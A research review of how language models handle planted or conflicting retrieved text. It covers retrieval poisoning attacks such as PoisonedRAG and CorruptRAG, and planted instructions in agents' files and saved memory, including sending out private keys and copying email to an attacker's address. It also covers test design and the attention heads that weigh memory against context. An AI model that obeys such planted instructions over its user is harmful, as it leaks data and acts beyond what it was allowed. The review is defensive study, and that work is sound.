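Most of the retrieved passages may give the same answer because several sources agree or because one claim is repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these two cases. They made 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, places and products, so that no model could have a stored answer. In each conflict, two small tables gave different values for the same fact, such as a person's nationality. Thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 series chose between the two values.

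The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the choice:

$$SP=P(A\mid \text{tables with sources})-P(A\mid \text{tables without sources})$$

A model's source preference is 20 percentage points if its probability of choosing the value in table A rises from 50% to 70% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media account. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

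Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side more support against a government agency:

| Support for the social media value | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

The second copy of the text caused most of the shift and was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media value, even when it added no new source. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences.

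An attacker who plants five similar passages may therefore gain more influence than their evidence justifies. Repeated true passages should likewise work against the attacker. Pereira and colleagues found that a second copy of the document collection slightly lowered attack success, which is consistent with this, though they didn't test repetition separately.

Schuster and colleagues used exact copies in tables and read the models' choices from the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the models reason first. Passages in a real attack usually differ in wording, and a model that reasons before answering may notice that they have the same origin.

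### More correct texts in the collection

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that PoisonedRAG needs planted texts to outnumber correct ones. The researchers checked the five passages retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries without an attack, and most queries had fewer than three passages that implied the correct answer. A single planted passage therefore often has few correct ones to compete with, which may be why one still succeeded more than half the time in the study's tests.

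PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14% when more correct texts were added. The study's own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one planted text per question, and its success rate fell much less, from 97% to 80% for the AS version and from 95% to 81% for the AK version.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale. The study ran 13 attacks on five question sets, then repeated them after adding a medium or large number of correct texts to each collection. The table shows the results for three attacks on Natural Questions. It uses the study's F1 score for retrieval as the planted share of the retrieved passages. The two are equal when the number of planted texts matches the number retrieved, as it must on another dataset where F1 reaches 100%.

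| Attack | Planted share: original | Planted share: medium | Planted share: large | Success: original | Success: medium | Success: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 48% | 19% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% | 40% | 17% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 86% | 7% | 0% | 89% | 14% | 0% |

Success fell partly because the added texts pushed planted ones out of the top results. For PoisonedRAG, the model must also have adopted the planted answer less often when a planted passage was in the prompt. If 48% of the retrieved passages were planted on average, at least 48% of the questions had a planted passage in the prompt. A success rate of 11% then means that the model adopted the planted answer for at most 23% of those questions. By the same reasoning, the model adopted it for at least 60% of such questions in the original collection.

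PoisonedRAG worked much better when Zou and colleagues mixed planted and clean passages than it did with the expanded collections. This is probably because their clean passages often lacked the correct answer, while those in the expanded collections usually contained it. The studies also scored replies differently, so the passages may not explain the whole gap.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, CorruptRAG-AS had a success rate of at most 18% in the five medium collections and at most 3% in the large ones, yet they name it as an attack that stays effective in these expanded collections. CorruptRAG-AK is the one that did, with success rates of 47% to 66% in the medium collections and 12% to 44% in the large ones. CorruptRAG needs only one planted text per question, but the retrieval scores imply that the benchmark planted several.

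CorruptRAG-AK's entire decline on Natural Questions could be due to its planted text reaching the prompt less often. These figures don't show that the extra correct texts made the model less likely to adopt the planted answer. An operator who adds correct documents to a collection should therefore log what reaches the prompt, since the protection may disappear if a later change to the retriever makes it return the planted text again.

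### The order of the passages

The position of a passage can decide which side wins, and the direction differs between models. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* put one agreeing and one opposing passage in the prompt and swapped them. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning:

| Model | PopQA: agreeing passage first | PopQA: opposing passage first | StrategyQA: agreeing passage first | StrategyQA: opposing passage first |
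|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

ChatGPT favoured whichever passage came first, while PaLM 2 favoured the last. Llama-2-7B's ratio changed by almost 50 points on PopQA but by only 2 on StrategyQA, so the size of the effect depends on the dataset as well as the model.

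These models are old, and their particular biases are weak evidence about current ones. Schuster and colleagues still found position effects in newer open-weight models, and the models with stronger position effects tended to show weaker source preferences. When a study fixes the order of the passages, a position effect can look like resistance. If a retriever always lists the planted passage first, for example, a model that favours the last passage will look unusually safe.

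### Relevance, style and source

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which of two genuine web passages a model follows. For contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, they paired passages that supported opposite answers. They compared each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of comparisons in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant.

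The best predictor of a passage's win rate was how closely it matched the question, measured with the kind of vectors a retriever uses. The correlation was strong for every model except GPT-4. Readability and range of vocabulary didn't correlate with the win rate, and tone had only a small effect. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages to check whether these features affected the win rate. Making a passage more obviously relevant to the question raised it. Adding scientific references or using a more objective style had little effect or lowered it.

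Relevance can therefore make a passage more likely both to reach the model and to be adopted. In a working system, though, every passage in the prompt has already ranked highly for relevance, so the remaining differences may be too small to determine the answer. The questions in this study were also disputed. A model may rely more on relevance when it has no firm answer, as with a question about aspartame, than when it already knows the answer, as with who runs OpenAI.

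A source label can decide between otherwise equal passages without outweighing larger differences in content, so the weak effect of scientific references that Wan and colleagues found need not contradict Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer official sources. Schuster and colleagues compared tables that were identical apart from one value and the source. Wan and colleagues used passages that differed in many ways at once, and they left out web addresses and other information about where each passage came from.

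All 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The age, gender or academic title of a named person made little difference. An operator whose prompt shows the source of each passage should include those labels when reproducing a failure, because a model may favour a ministry's passage over a conflicting one planted under an unknown account.

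The probability of abstaining varied much more between models, even within a family. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts with no source information, where neither value had better support. Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B gave it 2.0%. All three OLMo-2 models gave it 1.0% or less.

Asking a model which passage it trusts doesn't help much, and an investigator will learn more by changing the prompt and observing the reply. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the passages that models rated as convincing and the ones they followed. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer significantly reversed the preference shown in the conflict test.

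### Removing the rival passages

The test starts from the exact prompt in which the model ignored the planted passage. The tester removes one of the other passages, reruns the question, puts the passage back and removes the next. If $a$ is the adoption rate with every passage present and $a_{-j}$ the rate without passage $j$, the effect of that passage is

$$\Delta_j=a_{-j}-a$$

A large positive value means passage $j$ was lowering adoption. For a single question, the rates come from repeated runs, perhaps 20 of each version. It's better to replace the removed passage with an irrelevant one of similar length than to leave a gap, so that the planted passage keeps its position.

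Removing one passage at a time can miss the cause when two passages have the same effect. Suppose the prompt holds a planted passage naming Tim Cook, two passages naming Sam Altman and two irrelevant ones. The model may answer "Altman" whichever single passage the tester removes, because at least one Altman passage always remains. The tester should also remove both together. The four passages other than the planted one can be kept or removed in 16 combinations, few enough to test them all.

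If the model answers "Cook" after both Altman passages are removed, those passages had kept its answer correct. If it still answers "Altman" with only the planted passage left, the cause is its memory, the prompt's instructions or the passage itself. The tester can then check the planted passage for the true answer and for details that fit only that answer.

Two more runs test the effects of repetition and order. In one, the tester deletes duplicate passages on both sides, leaving one copy of each claim. In the other, the tester moves the planted passage from first to last and keeps the rest in the same order. If either change alters the answer, a comparison between models needs to use the same number of copies on each side and try every passage in every position.

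## When the planted text is an instruction or harmful advice

A model can reject a planted instruction without having a competing answer, which it would usually need to reject a false fact. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy all outgoing email to an outside address, an assistant can reject it on the grounds that the document has no authority to give orders, even without any information about the company's email policy.

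Harmful advice is aimed at the user, and the model only passes it on. For example, a document might tell administrators to switch off login checks during an emergency. A model can recognise that this is dangerous without knowing the correct procedure. It can then leave the advice out, add a warning or refuse to answer. A closed-book test may therefore not help explain why the model ignored the passage.

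### Dangerous advice in the prompt

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether five models would repeat dangerous technical advice. In each of 15 scenarios, the prompt contained five harmless documents and two planted ones. The first planted document was mostly ordinary text on a security topic, and the second gave the dangerous advice. Both were always in the prompt, so the results don't depend on a retriever.

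The study counted an attack as successful if the reply contained usable attack instructions. A program judged this by matching patterns and comparing the reply's words with the planted advice. For safety violations, GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful each reply was. Another score measured how many words the reply shared with the planted advice.

With only 15 scenarios per model, the rates are very uncertain. The table adds 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

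$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is 15 and $z$ is 1.96.

| Model | Attack success | Interval | Safety violations | Interval | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% (7) | 25–70% | 33.3% (5) | 15–58% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% (8) | 30–75% | 86.7% (13) | 62–96% | 12.0% |
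| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% (8) | 30–75% | 86.7% (13) | 62–96% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% (9) | 36–80% | 6.7% (1) | 1–30% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 | 93.3% (14) | 70–99% | 93.3% (14) | 70–99% | 56.8% |

GPT-5.3 has the lowest attack success rate, while Claude has the fewest safety violations. The rankings probably differ because a reply that rejects the advice can still count as an attack success, as it can with substring matching. The judge found no safety violation in at least eight of the nine Claude replies that counted as attack successes. Thornton says that Claude acknowledged the retrieved content without giving usable instructions, and Claude's low word overlap is consistent with this.

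GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern, with at least five of its 13 safety violations not counted as attack successes. Either the program missed harmful replies that used different words, or the judge was too strict. Thornton reports no human check of the judge, which was one of the five models tested and so graded its own replies.

GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by only two scenarios in attack success, and GPT-5.3 ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the others ran at 0.3. Llama 4's lead over GPT-5.3 is less likely to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.014), but it is one of ten possible comparisons among the five models. The 12-scenario gap between Claude and GPT-4o in safety violations is far too large to be chance.

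A low score may mean that the model refused because of the question, rather than because it distrusted the document. The scenarios that Thornton describes in detail use suspicious questions, such as how to bypass a company's authentication. But when Thornton left out the second planted document, no model produced malicious output, so the dangerous content did come from that document.

Thornton credits Claude's result to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, and blames Llama's on the lack of proprietary safety layers. The study tested neither explanation, and the models differ in many other ways. Three of the five models come from OpenAI, so the study compares three developers, two of which have only one model each.

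### Instructions hidden in an agent's working files

In a much larger comparison, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents, which carry out a task by running commands on a computer. The 40 tasks included fixing bugs and writing documentation. During a task, an agent could come across one of 56 planted instructions in a file, a configuration setting or a program's output. These included instructions to send out private keys, create an administrator account or install untrusted software.

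Each run received several scores:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Judged success | Runs in which an LLM judge finds that the planted instruction influenced the agent's actions or decisions |
| Verified success | Runs in which a program finds physical evidence, such as an altered credentials file |
| Refusal | Runs that the judge labels as refusals |
| Useful work | Runs in which the judge finds that the agent completed the user's task |

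Judged success doesn't include noticing or quoting a planted instruction, so it avoids the main flaw in word matching. In 26,220 runs without a defence, judged success averaged 19.6% across models and verified success averaged 15.4%. The next table gives the judged rates by family.

| Family | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 3.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 18.5% (Claude 3 Haiku) |
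| Gemma | 2 | 13.8% (Gemma 3 27B) | 18.7% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| Qwen | 3 | 10.4% (Qwen3-4B) | 25.7% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| GPT | 5 | 8.4% (GPT-5-Nano) | 33.8% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Llama | 2 | 22.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 29.9% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Gemini | 4 | 17.6% (2.5 Flash-Lite) | 41.9% (3.1 Flash-Lite Preview) |

The family averages range from about 10% for Claude to 26% for Llama, a gap of 16 points. The GPT models alone span 25 points, so family predicts a model's resistance less well than one might expect.

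Newer models weren't consistently safer. Attacks on GPT-5 had a judged success rate of 26.3%, compared with 16.8% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Claude, the rate fell from 18.5% with Claude 3 Haiku to 8.4% with Haiku 4.5.

Some older models may look safe because they perform tasks poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of the tasks when there was no attack. An agent that gets stuck early may never read the planted instruction, or may fail to carry it out. Attack success rates still count those runs. Models that took more steps in attack-free runs tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50), but there was no such link between steps and attack success among runs of the same model.

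People labelled 219 runs and found that the agent had complied in 60. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of those 60. Different judges had disagreed on nearly half of the 219 runs, so GPT-4o-mini probably misses a smaller share overall. The program can also be wrong, because an agent can leave matching evidence while doing something it would have done anyway.

### When resistance costs useful work

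The useful-work scores show what an attack does to an agent that mostly doesn't obey it:

| Model | Judged success | Verified success | Useful work, no attack | Useful work, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
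| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano had the same judged success rate, but Haiku lost 22.4 points of useful work under attack while GPT-5-Nano lost almost none. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would do better against Haiku. The figure without an attack comes from 40 runs and has a standard error of about 7 points, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

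Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5, by contrast, often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate part of the task and carried it out along with the requested work. The user would still get the work they asked for, so they might not suspect anything.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance because a limit on the cost of each run cut many of the model's runs short.

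Every model openly refused in 1.0% of runs or less. In an earlier set of results, the agent left the user's task unfinished in 98 of 100 refusals. Some of those agents had believed a planted message saying that the work was forbidden, so a refusal can mean that the attack worked.

### The program around the model

INFUSE gave its agents a simple program that ran one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated attacks that had already succeeded in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. The program around the model clearly matters, though some drop was likely anyway because the attacks were chosen for having worked once.

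Nguyen and colleagues' figures show little sign that the ranking of models changes from one tool to another, although they conclude that it may. Attacks that had succeeded in the first program also succeeded in Claude Code 28.0% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Multiplying these by each model's original attack success rate on the same set of attacks gives about 3%, 9% and 19%, which is the original order. These products are minimum estimates, because an attack that failed in the first program might succeed in Claude Code.

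The operator's prompt also affects how often attacks succeed. On a set of tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded, Nguyen and colleagues told five models to follow only the user's request and repeated this instruction after everything the agent read. The average judged attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on useful work varied, from a gain of 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to a loss of 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Having each model first rewrite the text in neutral language worked less well, and it slightly raised the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

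Training can also help. Unlike Thornton, INFUSE compared two Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, which had received extra training against planted instructions. The share of attacks judged successful fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8B model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70B model.

All 56 planted instructions were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the model could succeed more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which people found more than 8,000 successful attacks, including at least one against each of the 13 models tested. Ranking the models would also require the number of attempts on each.

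### Instructions that wait in memory

Some agents save notes for later conversations, so a planted instruction can reach the model long before there is anything for it to do. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured saving and obeying separately. The test had four sessions:

1. The user asked the agent to look up company compliance rules and save any it found. The document collection contained a false rule that copies of all outgoing email must go to an address controlled by the attacker.
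2. The user asked for something unrelated.
3. The user again asked for something unrelated.
4. The user asked the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project status email.

The agent's saved notes carried over between sessions, but its conversations did not. Leong checked whether the notes contained the attacker's address after the first session, and whether the agent ever tried to email that address. The main test covered 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most had 10 runs, and four had 40.

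Eighteen of the 29 models sent email to the attacker at least once. As in INFUSE, newer versions weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 emailed the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.1 did in all 10. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually saved the attacker's address but never sent anything to it in 40 runs each, so they seemed to retain the instruction without acting on it.

That result did not hold when Leong changed the last session. Originally, the user asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it, and these three models sent almost no email to anyone. In Leong's follow-up, the user provided three project updates and asked the agent to send the email.

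| Model | Saved the address | Sent to attacker, draft requested | Sent to attacker, sending requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The first column comes from the draft-only runs. Leong concludes that the zeros occurred because those runs involved no decision to send, so they aren't evidence of resistance. The follow-up changed both the content and the request, so it can't show which change mattered.

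What the model wrote in its notes affected whether the agent sent email to the attacker. In the follow-up runs of GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, it did so in 11 of the 17 runs where the notes contained a plain forwarding rule, and in none of the other 23, where the notes held a warning, a request to verify the rule or no mention of the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the address too, but only as part of a security warning. Counting every saved address as a successful attack would have overstated how often the attack worked on these models.

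### Resistance that was only a broken test

Leong's study also shows that a model can appear to resist a planted instruction it never saw. In an early version of the test, none of the 21 models sent email to the attacker in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so the agents had never seen the attacker's address. Once the collection contained the planted text, three Gemini models that had looked resistant did send email to the attacker: Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1 of 10 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in all 10.

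The other false alarm came from a bug in the tool that saved notes, which kept the rule's label but discarded its text. GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in 10 runs with the bug, but sent something in all 10 runs without it on the same day.

Leong doesn't count Claude Opus 5's result of zero as resistance, because a content filter ended every session in which the model retrieved a document. Before crediting a model with resistance, an investigator should check the logs to confirm that the planted text reached the model, that the tools worked and that no outside filter stopped the run.

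A model may also recognise a planted instruction when asked about it, yet obey it when acting as an agent. Leong asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether documents were malicious. Each flagged the false email rule 50 times out of 50 and none of the harmless documents shown alongside it. But when run as agents, GPT-5.1 obeyed that rule in every run and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it in half. The judging test used the same malicious document every time, so it doesn't show whether these models could spot others.

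Even a direct prohibition works for some models and not others. Leong added a rule to the system prompt against acting on email policies retrieved from memory. GPT-5.1's rate of acting on them fell from 50 of 50 to 0 of 50, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 50 of 50.

### The same claim as a statement and as a command

A tester can check whether a model resists commands in particular by planting the same content as a command and as a statement. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) came close to this in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, where they had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and supplier offers, into standard forms. Some of the inserted passages were commands to override the model's instructions, and others were claims that a piece of information was wrong and needed changing.

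GPT-4o followed the override commands in 30% of trials and made the false changes in 100%. A Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, followed none of the commands but made the false changes in 45% of trials. This suggests that models trained to resist obvious commands can still accept false information.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the false information was also worded as a request, and the results combine text hidden in documents with text added directly to the prompt. Watson and colleagues also scored replies by searching for telltale text, which could count a warning as a successful attack. In one reply, Claude used the correct price but mentioned the false one while reporting a suspected attack.

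A cleaner test uses one false answer and two passages. One passage states that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and the other tells the model to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who does. The tester puts each in the prompt directly, because a retriever may fetch one kind of text more often than the other, and keeps the source label, length and position the same. The questions should include some that the model can answer closed-book and some that it can't. Suppose the planted answer then appears at these rates:

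| Questions | Planted as a statement | Planted as a command |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 40% | 10% |
| Model doesn't know the answer | 90% | 12% |

These invented figures would mean that memory protects the model from the false statement but does little to help it resist the command. If the model also followed the command much more often on questions it can't answer, it might be treating the command as evidence that Tim Cook is the right answer. A second command that makes no factual claim, such as one telling the model to reply with an unrelated word, would help to show whether the model is believing the planted text or obeying it.

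Testing harmful advice requires a different pair of passages, one with the dangerous advice and one with harmless advice in the same form from the same source. If the model repeats only the harmless advice, it probably left out the other because of the danger and would otherwise have used the document. The tester should also ask the question with clean documents, to check whether the model refuses to answer even without the planted advice.

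When a tester plants a command for an agent, the user's task must involve the kind of action the command requests. An agent asked only to write a draft might send no email, whatever its notes contain. The tester should also include a genuine instruction, such as a step in a setup guide to install a required package. If the agent ignores that too, it is safe from planted commands only because it can't follow ordinary documentation.

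## What happens inside the network

In the tests described so far, researchers change the prompt and observe the reply. If a model's weights are public, they can also change one part of its computation and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have done this for conflicts like those created by planted facts, mostly with small models and single false sentences.

### Heads, layers and the running state

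A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention block adds, and $m_i^l$ is what the feed-forward block adds. An attention block contains several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the token it is updating. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time, and these blocks seem to hold much of what the model learned in training.

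The model predicts the first token of its reply from its state at the last token of the prompt. After the final layer, it converts that state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A name in a passage can affect the first token of the reply only if attention heads carry it to the last position. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two such "mover heads", which carry a country's name there when the model has to name that country's capital.

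Because the blocks only add to the state, researchers can estimate how much each head raises or lowers the logit of a particular answer. Recall from memory also combines contributions by adding them. For prompts about which sport a person plays, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found some heads that fetch facts about the person and others that fetch many possible sports. Both kinds of head support the correct sport.

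### Following one false capital

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced a conflict through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence. By disabling parts of the network in turn, they found three stages:

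1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the tokens of the sentence and the question.
2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France").
3. In the later layers, some heads draw "Paris" from the tokens for France, while others copy "Rome" from the false sentence.

The evidence for the third stage comes from blocking one attention route at a time. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, stopping the last token from attending to "Rome" made the stored answer more likely, while stopping it from attending to "France" in the false sentence made that answer less likely. Jin and colleagues call the two kinds of head memory heads and context heads.

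When a true sentence came before the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, mostly by copying it from the true sentence instead of recalling it from memory. This suggests that a passage containing the true answer can counter a false one even when the model's memory contributes little. Placing the true sentence first may have contributed to this result, though.

### Scaling and removing heads

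A single head can have a large effect. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave Pythia-1.4B 62,992 prompts with false capitals. The unchanged model gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43%. They then multiplied the output of one memory head, out of 384 heads in the model, by −0.7, which reversed its contribution. The false capital now appeared 86.2% of the time and the true one 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the false capital.)

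Strengthening the same head, which an operator worried about planted passages would want to do, had a much smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head also seems to store geography rather than control how much the model trusts its memory in general. The words it promoted were largely geographical, and the same change didn't have the same effect on CounterFact, a set of facts on many subjects, where the model gave both the false and the stored answers less often.

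Jin and colleagues had more success removing several heads at once, choosing them by their effect on capital-city prompts. The table shows how often three of their eight models gave the false capital.

| Model | Unchanged | Context heads removed | Memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8% | 0.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 62.5% | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53.7% | 1.2% | 97.4% |

The same heads had less effect on other kinds of fact. On questions about countries, removing GPT-J's context heads lowered its use of the false answer only from 46.0% to 40.5%.

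In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The most active heads all attended to the false answer, including those that helped the true one. These helpful heads worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", and hardly by raising that of "Apple". Making a few of them attend *more* to the false answer therefore strengthened the true one substantially. A model that ignores a planted answer may have attended to it closely, so attention weights alone can't show whether the model used it.

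A replication supports much of this account but narrows it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original test prompts, although the original study reported selecting prompts that met this condition. For the rest, the model may have had no firmly stored answer to compete with the false one, so the 96% rate at which it favoured the false answer in the original study may partly reflect missing knowledge.

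With the prompts properly filtered, the main findings held for both models, but the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were far less specialised. One head contributed heavily to the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Turning the second sentence into a question also lowered the false answer's logit, presumably because the model could no longer repeat the first sentence. In GPT-2 small, changing the chosen heads didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original data. More than half of that data concerned vehicles or electronics.

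### Heads that change roles

Memory heads and context heads may not be separate kinds of component. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared three kinds of prompt: a question with no conflicting text, a question after one false sentence, and a question after a coherent false passage with supporting detail. They removed heads from Gemma-2B one at a time. The table shows how removing each of the four most influential heads changed the probability of the false capital.

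| Layer and head | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context contained one false sentence, removing any of these four heads made the false answer more likely, so all four had been supporting the stored answer. When the context contained a coherent passage, the last two had been promoting the false answer. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both stored knowledge and information from the context, which they call superposition, and that a head's effect depends on the state it receives from earlier layers.

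Removing several heads together can help less than removing fewer, even when each removal helps on its own. With the coherent passage, the unchanged model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. The most helpful single removal raised this to 0.12, and the top three together raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten helped when removed alone. This can happen because changing an early head alters the input to later ones, so a later head that was promoting the false answer may then behave differently.

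Li and colleagues use a toy model to show how one head could learn both jobs. It has two layers with one head each, and it learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating the token that followed an earlier trigger word. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the stored fact if

$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the second head attends to the token it could copy and to the subject, respectively. $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it then promotes the copied token and the stored fact. If $C_1=2$ and $C_2=1$, the head has to promote the stored fact more than 2.7 times as strongly as the copied token for the model to answer from memory. Because $C_1$ and $C_2$ are exponentiated, a small change in attention can reverse the answer. A toy model can show only that ordinary training could produce the overlap, not that large models work this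 way.

Their method for controlling real models, Just Run Twice (JuICE), tries to avoid the cancelling. It uses four examples to find about five heads whose scaling helps, or at least does no harm, in every kind of prompt. It then runs the model once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so the correction doesn't depend on heads that earlier changes have altered.

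The next table gives the share of correct answers from memory, averaged over six kinds of fact. "Heads removed" is Jin and colleagues' earlier method, using 200 examples to choose the heads.

| Model | Change | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Heads removed | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2B | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
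| Llama-2-7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Heads removed | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

The coherent false passage almost completely stopped both models from giving the stored answer. With JuICE, they gave it nearly as often as if there had been no passage, so the passage had evidently not erased the memory.

Removing heads also lowered Gemma's score by 17 points when there was no conflict, so the method damaged ordinary recall. Li and colleagues say that heads chosen on capital cities help only with closely related facts. Their figures for coherent passages support this: Llama-2-7B reached 84.0% on official languages but 12.1% on company headquarters. With one false sentence instead of a coherent passage, however, it reached 74.0% on headquarters, close to its 75.2% without any conflict.

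JuICE can't distinguish a planted passage from a true correction. It pushed the same models towards the passage when it used a different set of attention heads, so the operator must already know which source to trust.

### A late shift that barely predicts the answer

Most of this work uses short answers and models without chat training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studied chat models that answered in two or three sentences. The conflicting documents were genuine but outdated, such as medical advice that the authorities had since withdrawn. They create the same conflict as an attacker's planted passage when the model knows the current answer.

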